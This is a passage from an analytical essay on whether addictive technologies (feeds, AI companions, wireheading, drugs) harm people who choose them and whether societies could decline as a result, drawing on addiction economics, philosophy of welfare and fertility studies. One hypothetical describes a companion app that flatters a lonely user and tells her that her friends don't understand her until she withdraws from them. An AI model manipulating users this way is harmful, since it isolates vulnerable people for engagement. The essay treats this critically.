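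A better test would randomly give some people an assistant for months, track how they spent their time, and then remove the assistant for long enough that irritation and lack of practice could wear off. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes a six-month randomised trial of AI and human exercise partners that had some of these features, including a three-month phase to see whether any change in behaviour lasted after the support ended. The two explanations predict different results for a test of this kind on AI help with work or study.

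| What to measure | If effort has moved | If effort has been lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and effort spent on other demanding activities | Rises by roughly what the assistant saves | Stays the same or falls |
| Persistence on a new task that AI can't do | Unchanged | Falls |
| Persistence without AI, when success earns real money | Close to that of people who never had AI | Still lower |
| Persistence some weeks after losing the assistant, with practice | Recovers | Stays low |

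The payment matters because participants in Liu and colleagues' study lost nothing by skipping, so skipping may have been a reasonable way to save effort. The researchers would also need to test skill separately, for example by paying people enough that nearly everyone tries. If those who had used AI then did as well as the others, they would have kept their skill and lost only some of their willingness to use it.

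## Whether it is a harm if people choose it

Most of the adults described so far chose what they used. People downloaded their companion apps, and Heath's patient protested when Heath took away the button. Someone could therefore object that a technology which gives adults what they choose does not harm them, whatever it does to their motivation:

1. Adults choose these technologies and know roughly what they are getting.
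2. What an informed adult chooses is better for her, by her own lights, than the alternatives she had.
3. Something that is better for a person by her own lights does not harm her.
4. So these technologies do not harm the adults who choose them.

The objection that a technology isn't harmful if people choose it should be taken seriously, partly because people who try to protect others from their own pleasures are often wrong. In the eighteenth century, for example, moralists worried about young women reading novels.

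The first premise is false of children and of anyone who doesn't know what a product has been tuned to do. It is true of many adults, so if the argument fails for them, it must fail somewhere else. One gap is in the phrase "than the alternatives she had". A product can make those alternatives worse, as TikTok did for the students who would have paid to have everyone leave it.

### Does choosing something show that it is good for you?

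Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. Addiction is a hard case for this method, because many addicts say they would rather stop. Becker and Murphy argue in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that the addict follows a consistent plan to get the most satisfaction over time.

In their model, a person's satisfaction depends on how much she uses now, c, and on a stock of past use, S. The stock grows with use and wears off at a rate δ:

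change in S = c − δS

Past use of a good raises the value of using it now and, if the good is harmful, leaves the user worse off overall. Someone who has drunk heavily in the past feels worse in general but gains more from the next drink. She counts the future damage as part of the price. If a bottle costs $10 and she expects it to do $15 of damage to her later health and earnings, its full price is $25, and she buys it only if it is worth that much to her.

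Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads her to use more of it later. This definition also covers jogging and religion, which they call beneficial addictions because past practice makes the person better off.

The model can explain why a temporary shock sometimes starts a lasting addiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the stock, S, wears off each week and that a person's best plan is to use 0.3S − 1 units a week. At a stock of 10 she uses 2 units, replacing the 2 that wear off. At 9 she uses 1.7 and loses 1.8, so the stock shrinks, and in about 20 weeks she stops using. But if a divorce pushes her stock up to 12, she uses 2.6 and loses 2.4, so the stock grows. After half a year she is using about 9 units a week, although the divorce is long over and she has followed the same rule throughout.

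Becker and Murphy respond to the objection that real addicts are miserable by arguing that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier if someone stopped them. They compare a smoker who says she wants to quit but can't to a single person who says he wants to marry but can't. In their view, she will quit when she finds a way to do it whose long-term benefits justify the short-term pain.

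They have evidence that addicts respond to incentives. They cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Estimates using their model imply that a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes eventually reduces smoking by about 6%. Loewenstein and Rick, reviewing the economics of addiction, report that some studies have confirmed the theory's critical prediction, that people use less of a drug now if they expect its price to rise later, but that newer research has challenged some of its other predictions and assumptions.

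Even if the theory is correct, it supports the second premise less than its title suggests. Becker and Murphy use a weak concept of rationality that allows someone to ignore the future completely, and they themselves ask whether we should call such a person rational. An addict could meet their definition and still ruin the next thirty years of her life for one evening.

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, propose instead that addicts' substance use is often a mistake, that past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and that they understand this and try to manage it. Their less technical *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005) describes a person who is usually in a "cold" mode, in which she chooses what she prefers. A cue such as a familiar bar can put her into a "hot" mode, in which she always uses the substance, whatever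 she prefers. The more she has used it before, the more likely she is to enter the hot mode.

Bernheim and Rangel base the hot mode on the separation of wanting from liking. In their view, a drug that acts directly on dopamine makes the brain forecast far too much reward. They think the addict has one set of preferences and a faulty forecast, rather than two selves with different preferences, so her choice in the hot mode is weak evidence of what is good for her. She may still use the drug in the cold mode, and that choice can be rational.

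The two theories differ most clearly about people who make an effort to restrict their own choices. Suppose a woman has a 40% chance of drinking tonight, and could give a friend the key to the drinks cabinet for 5 units of effort. If she drinks only when it is worth it to her, with an average net gain of 8 units, giving up the key would lose her an expected 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 units of benefit on top of the effort. If a cue would make her drink against her preferences and leave her 30 units worse off, giving up the key would prevent an expected loss of 0.4 × 30 = 12 units. That is more than the 5 units of effort, so she should hand over the key.

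| What the addict is offered | Becker and Murphy's prediction | Bernheim and Rangel's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A treatment that wears down the effects of past use | She may pay for it | She may pay for it |
| A locked clinic that leaves her cravings as they are | She would prefer a clinic that supplied the drug on request | She may pay for the lock |
| A medicine whose only effect is to make drinking unpleasant | She refuses it | She may take it |

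People do buy the restrictions. Bernheim and Rangel note in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), an earlier version of the theory, that many addicts enter a clinic expecting to have cravings there and wanting to control how they respond. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes them ill if they drink. The phone users who gave up money to keep a tool for limiting their own use were also buying a restriction. Bernheim and Rangel also report that in 2000, 70% of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. Becker and Murphy can explain failed attempts as experiments with different methods, but they have more trouble explaining why someone would pay to lose an option.

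However, paying for a restriction doesn't prove that the later choice is a mistake. A person may care more about the present than she did when she made her plan. Bernheim and Rangel accept that this could explain why she restricts herself. If it does, it is unclear whether we should judge her welfare by her earlier preferences or her later ones. They prefer their own theory partly because some addicts call their choice a mistake even while making it. That is suggestive, but people also say this about ordinary indulgences, such as a second slice of cake.

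Their theory has gaps too. They cite rats that supposedly ignored food and water for brain stimulation, which exaggerates what the early experiments showed. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* points out that the theory does not explicitly consider natural recovery from addiction, which is widespread. Smith and Tasnádi (2005), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, find biological support both for Becker and Murphy's idea that past use increases present use and for the importance of cues, attention and self-control. So each theory may describe part of addiction.

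The second premise is therefore too strong. A choice is fairly good evidence of what is good for someone if she makes it calmly and still endorses it later, but much weaker evidence if the product supplies the cue for it. A phone that lights up on the table supplies such a cue every few minutes. However, Bernheim and Rangel developed their theory for drugs, and they consider it debatable whether people can be clinically addicted to the internet.

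### Whose desires count?

A defender of these technologies could accept this and judge them by what users want on reflection. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to have, or not to have, that desire. He imagined two addicts with the same craving. The *unwilling addict* wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the second desire to be the one he acts on. When he takes the drug, he feels that something other than himself has moved him. The *willing addict* is glad to have the craving and would try to renew it if it began to fade.

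The woman who begged her family to take away her brain stimulator was, at least at those moments, an unwilling addict. She was acting against what she wanted on reflection, so the argument from choice doesn't apply to her as it does to the willing addict. Frankfurt was writing about free will and responsibility, not welfare, but anyone who thinks a good life consists of getting what you want on reflection will find it hard to say what is wrong with the willing addict's life.

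The case is harder when the technology made the addict willing. Suppose a woman downloads a companion app to get through a lonely winter and plans to delete it in spring. The app praises her for staying in and tells her that her friends don't understand her. By spring she no longer wants to see them and is glad she doesn't. Frankfurt later held that it does not matter how a person came to identify with a desire. On this view, she is now as free as anyone who has always preferred to be alone.

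John Christman, another philosopher, thinks the history does matter. He argues that a desire is a person's own only if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process. That seems closer to the truth about the companion app, but the woman may look back on the process and approve of it because the app led her to approve. Christman therefore also requires that the process did not distort the thinking by which she judges it. It is hard to find anyone who could check this, because her friends are not neutral and her earlier self knew less about living with the app than she does now.

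One partial check is to have someone stop using a product for a while, then ask again whether she wants it. In a 2020 study mentioned earlier, researchers paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Participants still used it less than before once they were free to return, so part of their earlier use was evidently habit. But a break changes people too, so we can't assume that what someone wants after four weeks without a product is what she "really" wants.

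We also can't reject every desire that someone else produced. A good piano teacher may turn a bored child into an adult who loves Schubert, and few people would call that love inauthentic. But the teacher would probably change her methods if the child became miserable. Software that counts only minutes of use has no such check, so a user's eventual enthusiasm for the product is weaker evidence of benefit than the pianist's enthusiasm for music.

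Philosophers have studied a related problem, that of *adaptive preferences*, which people form to fit the options available to them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have used the idea to explain why people in severe deprivation may report being satisfied. If someone has stopped wanting enough food or an education because she could never get them, satisfying the desires she has left does not show that her life is going well.

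Helpful systems could have a similar effect. A pupil who relies on an assistant until he can't write an essay himself may decide that writing essays was never worth doing. Like the fox, he dismisses what is out of his reach, but he could have learned to write essays when he began using the assistant. He may also be right, since people can live well without writing essays.

Critics say the label "adaptive" is easy to misuse. Elizabeth Barnes has objected to applying it to disabled people's satisfaction with their lives, because this lets outsiders dismiss testimony from the people who know most about those lives. An old man who gives up running and learns to enjoy walking has also adapted his preferences, and there is nothing wrong with that. Calling a preference adaptive gives us a reason to investigate it, but doesn't by itself show that the person has been harmed. We could, for example,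 teach the pupil to write and see whether he still thinks writing is pointless.

### The experience machine

Some people would say that where a desire comes from matters much less than how life feels. This is close to *hedonism about well-being*. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble defines hedonism as the view that lives can go well or badly for us only because we can feel pleasure and pain. Bramble thinks the best reason to believe it is the "experience requirement", the principle that nothing can benefit or harm you unless it affects what you experience. For a hedonist, a loss of motivation harms a person only if it leaves her with less pleasure or more pain.

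Bramble names the experience machine as one of three objections that have left hedonism with few advocates. Robert Nozick described the machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and have whatever experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you come out briefly to choose the next two years' experiences. In the tank, you believe that everything is really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If he was right, we care about something besides how life feels.

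People might also refuse the machine because they prefer whatever they already have. To test this, Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, told students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could stay or leave. Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried both a version close to Nozick's and one about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences there.

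| Scenario | Share who chose the machine |
| --- | --- |
| Weijers: you are in the real world and may enter | 16% |
| De Brigard: you are in the machine and know little about your real life | 46% |
| De Brigard: you are in the machine and are really in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard: you are in the machine and are really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers: the stranger must choose one life or the other | 55% |

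Most people should have entered the machine in the first scenario if they cared only about pleasure, and left it in the others if they cared above all about reality. The students seem to have disliked giving up the life they knew, even to become a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard's groups had only about two dozen students each, so the gap between 46% and 50% is a single person. Some of Weijers's participants also refused the machine for reasons the scenario was supposed to exclude, such as fear that it would break down.

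These results weaken Nozick's objection but do not show that hedonism is true. About half the participants still preferred reality in versions designed to remove the bias. A survey also measures only what people choose, which we have just found to be unreliable evidence.

The bias also matters for the argument that people choose these technologies. Someone who has used a feed for three hours a day since she was fifteen is in the position of De Brigard's students, already connected and asked whether she wants to leave. She may choose to stay mainly because she is used to it. Likewise, someone who has never tried a new technology may refuse it only because she is used to living without it.

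Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study*, tested offers less drastic than the machine. People were more willing to take a pill that improved their experiences than to enter a machine, and even more willing to take one that improved how well they functioned. They seem to have objected more to losing touch with the rest of their lives than to artificial pleasure. The more careful defenders of wireheading claim that it wouldn't require anyone to lose touch in this way.

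### The case for wireheading

The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering. HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay on his website, predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will make this possible within a few centuries. According to EA Forum's *David Pearce*, he proposes to replace motivation by suffering with "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", rather than keep everyone at maximum bliss. People would still feel better or worse depending on what happened to them, but even their worst moments would be pleasant. He argues that the project is compatible with very different values, because people could go on caring about the same things.

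Suppose a person's mood now ranges from −5 on a terrible day to +5 on a wonderful one. Pearce would move the whole range up, say to between 5 and 15. A wonderful day would still feel 10 points better than a terrible one. If someone fixed her mood at 15, nothing could make her feel better or worse, and she might stop reacting to anything.

The learning rule described at the start supports part of this. Adding 10 to the reward at every moment of an endless life, with a discount factor of 0.9, raises the value of every situation by 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. Each prediction error therefore changes by 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0, and the learner chooses exactly as before. So in this model, constant high reward need not destroy motivation if the differences between outcomes remain. Human brains may not work like this. If part of our drive to see a doctor comes from pain being *bad*, not just worse than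 its absence, then raising everyone's mood might weaken self-preservation even if the differences remained.

Other defenders cite evidence from existing patients. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an article in which J. Taylor argues that cheap and safe wireheading would increase compassion and motivation. She cites experiments in which depressed people stimulated themselves only when they were depressed. If that is typical, people would use a stimulator roughly as they use a painkiller. But only a few people have ever controlled such a device, and one of them used it all day. Taylor also proposed the legal limit on the strength of stimulation mentioned earlier.

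Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, accepts most of the usual warnings about wireheading and looks for a design that avoids the problems they describe. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: *fast*, which comes from stimulants, exercise or anticipating something good; *slow*, from opioids or a hug; and *spiritual*, from philosophy, meditation or psychedelics. Drugs don't bring lasting happiness because the body adapts to them and produces the opposite feeling when they wear off. He thinks brain electrodes avoid this problem, but they lead some people to neglect food, sleep and their children. He considers fast euphoria especially risky because it reinforces whatever the person is doing, which is why people on methamphetamine may repeat one task for tens of hours.

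His solution is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily reduces a person's response to that kind and makes a different kind easier to reach. He imagines a couple, Link and Leona, who wake up full of drive and work hard, spend the afternoon in creative and spiritual states, and relax blissfully at night. They always feel good but never want to stay in one state for long, so they keep working, learning and seeing friends.

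This proposal answers the objection that wireheading must end in someone pressing a lever until she starves. But it doesn't exist, and Gómez-Emilsson expects the genetic engineering to need billions of dollars of research. The cycle would also have to keep working for decades in a brain that adapts to almost everything else. Anyone selling a partial version would have a reason to strengthen fast euphoria, which makes people want more, and to leave out the parts that make them stop.

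Gómez-Emilsson gives a practical reason for keeping motivation intact. Happy people who produce nothing that others will pay for would lose out to "pure replicators", his term for minds that put everything into surviving and reproducing and don't care how anyone feels. His wireheads therefore have to earn a living, partly by discovering pleasant states of mind and selling instructions for reaching them. If they could survive without working, this reason for staying motivated would disappear.

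The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly argues that the usual objection to wireheading depends on scarcity. The objection is that people who go directly for the reward skip the productive behaviour that would normally earn it, so others have to support them. If intelligent machines could supply practically unlimited wealth, people in permanent bliss would no longer be a drain on society, and others would have less reason to disapprove of them.

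Yampolskiy is right about the economic objection, but that objection only concerns the burden on other people. Even if machines support a family financially, they don't replace a father who has lost interest in his daughter. Wealth also doesn't settle whether permanent bliss is good for the person who has it.

### What different theories of welfare imply

Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into three groups. Hedonists judge how well a life goes by its pleasure and pain, desire theorists by whether people get what they want, and objective-list theorists by things such as health, knowledge, friendship and achievement, which they think are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. The table applies each theory to three people these technologies might produce.

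| | Craving without enjoyment | Bliss with self-neglect | Lasting contentment without ambition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasure | Bad | Good while it lasts, but possibly bad over a lifetime | Good |
| Desire | Bad if she would rather not have the craving | Depends on whether she wants to live this way | Good by her present desires, perhaps not by her earlier ones |
| Objective goods | Bad | Bad | Mixed, since she may have health and friends but achieves little |

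A person who craves something without enjoying it is badly off on nearly every view of well-being. In Berridge and Aldridge's terms, the drug or the feed has a high *decision utility*, which drives her choice, but a low *experienced utility*. Each use could count as a benefit only on the simplest desire theory, on which satisfying any desire is good for us, and even then we would have to subtract the other desires she neglects. The argument from choice is therefore weakest for products that people keep using after they stop liking them.

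A hedonist would judge the case of the person in bliss who neglects herself by adding up her well-being over her lifetime. Suppose that her bliss is worth 10 a year and kills her after two years, while an ordinary life would have been worth 3 a year for another forty. The bliss gives her a total of 20, and the ordinary life would have given her 120. To match that, the bliss would have to be worth 60 a year, or somebody would have to keep her alive for twelve years. If machines could feed and wash her for the full forty years, the total would be 400, and the hedonist would have to recommend the bliss. An objective-list theorist would still object that her life lacked knowledge, friendship and achievement. A desire theorist's verdict would depend on whether she was a willing addict and how she became one.

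The theories disagree most about a person who is content but has lost her ambition. A composer, for example, has wanted to write an opera since she was a student, but gradually loses interest in trying because an assistant writes better music than she does. Ten years later she lives with her husband, eats well, sees friends and never thinks about the opera. A hedonist would say she is no worse off as long as she enjoys this life at least as much as she would have enjoyed the one she gave up. Most desire theorists would say the same, unless they think her earlier ambition still counts after she has lost it. An objective-list theorist would say she has lost something important even though she doesn't miss it.

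It is hard to be confident that the objective-list theorist is right. We don't usually pity people who retire happily, and plenty of ambitious people make themselves and their families miserable. But we would probably feel differently if the composer had lost the ability to take an interest in anything new. She would then have little to fall back on if her husband died or the assistant stopped working, and even a hedonist should worry about that.

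A loss of self-preservation is easier to call a harm than a loss of motivation. Nearly every theory of well-being gives a reason to keep people alive and well, because the dead enjoy nothing, satisfy no new desires and achieve nothing. But to say that someone is worse off because she no longer wants to compose, study or work, we need either a view about what makes a life good or evidence that she herself would object to the change.

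## Whether whole societies could decline

Someone who is content without ambition may be no worse off herself. But if most of her neighbours became like her, somebody would still have to grow food, nurse the sick and raise children. In their 2018 paper on wireheading, Turchin and Denkenberger consider whether a society could end up with too few people willing to do such things. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

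1. Ways of stimulating the reward system are becoming stronger and cheaper.
2. Some will spread as knowledge rather than as goods, so the police will not be able to stop them by seizing supplies.
3. Heavy users neglect their work, their health and their children, and some die.
4. Societies have survived earlier addictions by banning them or by making milder forms part of normal life, but this takes time.
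5. If new methods arrive faster than societies can adapt, populations will shrink and institutions may fail.

Turchin and Denkenberger also discuss harmful knowledge, which can spread without anyone selling a product. In 2015 researchers engineered yeast that produces an opioid painkiller, and Turchin and Denkenberger expect people to make drugs at home in similar ways. They also mention the "choking game", which teenagers learn from one another. It killed at least 82 people in the United States between 1995 and 2007.

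Turchin and Denkenberger nevertheless think that reward stimulation alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction, because it is hard to imagine everyone doing the same thing at the same time. They think it could contribute to a collapse that also had other causes. They worry that people would not resist it. Unlike the victims of an epidemic, who want a cure, people who enjoy a new kind of stimulation may recommend it to their friends.

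A commenter on the version that Turchin posted on the Effective Altruism Forum called the idea of such a disaster "pretty absurd". The commenter argued that most people who could buy heroin don't, mainly because they think it is dangerous, so a more harmful device should put more people off. A device can also be switched off at the first sign of trouble, while a drug stays in the body. But fear of harm protects people much less when the harm takes years to appear than when something looks dangerous from the start. An off switch also helps little if the user controls it, as the woman with the brain stimulator did.

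### What a "super-drug" would need

To threaten the whole world, a "super-drug" would have to reach a large part of humanity and keep people using it for life. Turchin and Denkenberger list eight conditions for this. The table applies them to two digital products and to fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, but the verdicts are not Turchin and Denkenberger's.

| Condition | Social media feeds | AI companions | Fentanyl |
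| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spreads as knowledge, or needs only things that are easy to get | Mostly, since a phone is enough | Mostly | Partly, since tiny amounts are easy to smuggle |
| Simple to use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draws users towards ever higher doses | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Yes |
| Gives users a reason to spread it | Yes | Slightly | Partly, when users also sell |
| Has long-term effects that are not obvious | Possibly | Unknown | No, since an overdose kills quickly |
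| Does not look bad at first | Yes | Yes | Not if people know what it is |
| Overwhelms society's ability to control it | Not so far | Not so far | In some places |
| Has a supporting ideology | Hardly | Hardly | No |

Feeds meet most of the conditions for spreading, but those conditions don't include how much harm each user suffers. In the experiments on phone use, the average harm was small, and a modest payment got people to cut back. A product like this could reach billions of people without causing a catastrophe. Fentanyl does far more harm to each user, which is why most people avoid it.

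The conditions are also hard to meet together. Turchin and Denkenberger note that people would avoid something that killed quickly, and that very slow deaths would give society time to adapt. The damage would have to come after most people had started using the technology but before governments could react.

Cigarettes may be the closest example so far of a technology that could make a whole society decline. They were legal, sociable and easy to use, and the damage took decades to appear. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, about 42% of American adults smoked. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. Yet the world's population roughly quadrupled over that century, partly because most people killed by smoking die after they have had their children.

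### Opium in China and alcohol in Russia

Turchin and Denkenberger write, reasonably, that opiates contributed to a social crisis in nineteenth-century China. China's population still grew from roughly 430 million in 1850 to about 580 million at the 1953 census, after a century in which opium was widely available. That growth doesn't fit some people's picture of a nation drugged into helplessness. The population did fall in the middle of the nineteenth century, but mainly because of the Taiping civil war, which killed at least 20 million people.

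Historians disagree about how much harm opium did. Frank Dikötter, Lars Laamann and Zhou Xun argue in *Narcotic Culture* (2004) that most smokers used it in moderation, often as medicine, and that it had little effect on their lifespan. Critics think the book plays down the suffering of heavy users. Opium may also have harmed people who never smoked it. Some officials blamed the famine of the late 1870s partly on farmers planting poppies instead of grain.

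Alcohol in Russia is a much stronger case. For *Alcohol and cause-specific mortality in Russia* (2009), Zaridze and colleagues asked families in three Siberian cities how much their dead relatives had drunk. They attributed 59% of men's deaths and 33% of women's deaths at ages 15 to 54 to alcohol. Relatives may misremember, but national figures also support a large effect. Male life expectancy rose from about 62 to 65 in the mid-1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev restricted the sale of alcohol. It had fallen below 58 by 1994, after the restrictions had lapsed and the Soviet economy had collapsed.

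This is close to what Turchin and Denkenberger fear. Russians even used their knowledge of distilling to get around the restrictions, and so many made spirits at home that sugar ran short. But alcohol doesn't fully explain Russia's population decline. Births also fell, to fewer than 1.2 children per woman in 1999. Italian women were having almost as few children in the mid-1990s, when Italy's life expectancy was among the highest in the world.

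The decline was also reversible. According to the World Health Organization, Russians drank 43% less per person in 2016 than in 2003, and male life expectancy reached nearly 68 by 2018. The organisation credits higher taxes and limits on sales. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest instead that Russians found better alternatives in social networks and games. If they are even partly right, Russians replaced some of their drinking with a less dangerous source of artificial reward.

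They also say that alcohol devastated the native peoples of Siberia and America. It did great harm, but historians attribute most of the population loss to infectious disease, war and the seizure of land.

### Phones and falling birth rates

A society can also shrink without anyone dying early. In their classification of AI risks, Turchin and Denkenberger expect entertainment and artificial partners to lower fertility. *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) reports that fertility in the typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 1.71 children per woman in 2007 to 1.44 in 2023. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. The typical country was therefore about 0.39 short in 2007 and 0.66 short in 2023, so well over half of the 2023 shortfall already existed in 2007, the year the iPhone was released.

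The best evidence on phones comes from the period between June 2007 and February 2011, when AT&T was the only American network that offered the iPhone. People could make full use of one only where AT&T provided mobile data. Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, compared 914 counties where the network covered over 90% of residents with 1,399 where it covered under 10%. Births to teenagers fell by 26.0% in the high-coverage counties and 13.8% in the low-coverage counties.

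The covered counties were much more urban, so Myers and Hooper adjusted the comparison in two ways. One gave more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones, and the other gave more weight to those whose birth rates had followed a similar path. With these adjustments, they found that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5–8.0% at ages 15 to 19 and by 3.2–6.6% at ages 20 to 24, with smaller effects on older women. Over those four years, American births fell by 6.2 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. Myers and Hooper attribute 2.1 to 3.2 births per 1,000 of that decline, or 33–52%, to the iPhone.

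They checked whether births had simply fallen wherever mobile data was good. In areas covered by Verizon and Sprint, which didn't yet have the iPhone, they found no such effect on young women in 2008 and 2009. That is impressive, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The first adjustment relies so heavily on a few counties that it is about as precise as a comparison using 77.
- Births to young women in the covered counties seem to have begun falling a year before the iPhone went on sale.
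- The study found no effect on Black women, which is hard to explain if phones were the cause.
- Only about one in seven people aged 20 to 24 in covered areas owned an iPhone by 2011. To produce the estimated effect, births would have to fall by 14–37% among couples in which at least one partner had one. The top of that range seems high, although phones may also affect people through their friends.

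The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its figures stop in 2011. By 2024 the rate had fallen by about 15 births per 1,000 women. The 2.1 to 3.2 births are only 14–21% of that longer fall. The true share could be much larger, because nearly everyone has bought a smartphone since 2011, but this study can't show whether it is.

Fewer births also needn't mean that people have lost motivation or stopped looking after themselves. In ProMarket's *America's most effective birth control wasn't a policy. It was a phone* (2026), one of the researchers cautions that the study's design shows that births fell but not how, and that the effect was on the young and on unintended births. In national surveys, the share of girls aged 15 to 19 who had recently had sex hardly changed between 2002 and 2017–2019, while the share who had used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84% to 94%. A 17-year-old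 who learns about contraception on her phone and avoids an unwanted pregnancy is looking after herself better.

Other figures are consistent with a loss of interest in company. Outside work and class, Americans aged 15 to 19 spent 141 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 43 minutes in 2024. *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) offers an explanation based partly on coordination. Once enough teenagers spend their time on their phones, a teenager who would rather go out has nobody to meet. This resembles the trap that kept students on TikTok, and it could reduce time with friends even if teenagers wanted friends as much as before.

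To test for causation, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use the fact that mobile networks are harder to build on rugged ground, and they find that teenage births fell more where coverage was better. According to Marginal Revolution's *The collapse of teen fertility in the digital era* (2026), which quotes the abstract, they find the same effect in England and Wales, and the method also links coverage to a surge in teenage suicides. If correct, the suicide finding is far more serious evidence about self-preservation than any fall in births. But the method works only if rugged ground affects births and suicides through coverage alone, and hilly places differ from flat ones in many ways, including access to health care. The University of Cincinnati's *Pocket-sized population threat* (2026) describes the research as early-stage.

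*Wide and Shallow* attributes 43% of the American decline since 2007 to cheaper phones. In its model, people replace a few deep relationships with many shallow ones, so fewer couples form and those that do are weaker. The researchers chose the model's settings to match the decline they wanted to explain, so the good fit is only modest support for their explanation. They also report that about three-quarters of the recent fall in first births in Finland happened within couples, whereas they attribute 70% of a related decline in the United States to fewer people marrying.

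Phones are one of many possible explanations for the fall in birth rates. Contraception, girls' education, women's careers and the cost of raising children had lowered fertility long before 2007. The recession that began that year probably lowered it further for a while, but births didn't recover with the economy. Housing and childcare costs may matter too, though Myers and Hooper think none of the usual causes explains the timing. Some people are also having children later rather than not at all. Between 2007 and 2024, American birth rates fell by 70% at ages 15 to 19 but rose by 14% at ages 35 to 39.

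AI companions can't have started this decline, because Replika appeared only in 2017 and ChatGPT in late 2022. They might still deepen it. In the French trial described earlier, people who talked to chatbots for a month spent less time with friends and family, but a month is far too short to affect births. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to follow users' relationships for years, or compare places where companions became popular at different times.

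### Have other civilisations amused themselves to death?

If technology tends to have this effect, it might have done so on other planets. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we have seen no sign of intelligent life if it is common in our galaxy, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Miller (2006), in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that the aliens "just get addicted to computer games".

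Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks technology can improve a species' real prospects but is even better at faking the cues of survival and reproduction. In his view, the fakes improve faster than species evolve resistance to them. He calls this the "Great Temptation" and thinks it would lead most intelligent species to devote more and more to their pleasures and less to their children until they gradually died out.

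This explains the silence only if almost every civilisation gives in. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations arose in our galaxy and each had a 99% chance of giving in. On average, ten would survive, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. One survivor might be enough to fill the galaxy with signals or spacecraft. Miller's evidence for the trend is also thin. It is mainly that the companies with the most patents in 2005 were firms such as Sony and IBM rather than Boeing. Intelligent life may also be very rare, as Miller mentions, in which case the silence would need no further explanation.

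Miller also gives the best reply to his own argument. If personality is partly inherited, some families will resist the temptation and have more children, and their descendants will replace everyone else. Turchin and Denkenberger agree that natural selection would probably favour people who are guided more by rules than by rewards, but they doubt that humanity has enough time for that to happen.

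### How quickly could resistance spread?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a population has 90 people susceptible to a new technology and 10 who are resistant. Susceptible women average one child each and resistant women average 2.4. Suppose also that half of all children are girls, people have children only within their own group, and every child belongs to its parents' group. The susceptible group then halves each generation, while the resistant group grows by 20%.

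After one generation there are 45 susceptible and 12 resistant people, or 57 in all. Selection prevents extinction, but the total falls by nearly three-quarters, to 26 in the fourth generation, before it begins to rise. By the fifth, 90% of the population is resistant. If a generation lasts 30 years, the low point comes after about 120 years, and the population doesn't return to 100 until the thirteenth generation, almost 400 years after the start.

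The population recovers only if resistance is strongly inherited. If only half of resistant people's children are resistant, the resistant group multiplies by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 in each generation, so it shrinks too. To grow, it would have to pass its resistance to more than 83% of its children. If one in ten children of susceptible parents were also resistant, the fall would be slower, but the population would still eventually shrink by about 29% a generation.

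It also depends on the technology not improving. Suppose instead that children always take after their parents, but better products gradually overcome resistance. Resistant women have 2.4 children in the first generation, then 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6.

| Generation | Full inheritance | Half of resistant people's children are resistant | Technology overcomes resistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
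| 1 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 2 | 37 | 33 | 36 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 24 |
| 4 | 26 | 11 | 18 |
| 5 | 28 | 6 | 12 |

Real inheritance lies somewhere between these extremes. Twin studies suggest that genes account for roughly half of the differences between people in their risk of alcohol addiction, but they don't show how children would respond to a product that doesn't exist yet. Families also pass on habits and beliefs. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models family size as something children partly learn from their parents. It finds that fertility should rise again as people from large families make up more of the population, unless new ways of life keep arriving quickly enough to hold it down. The last column shows a similar race between resistance and technology.

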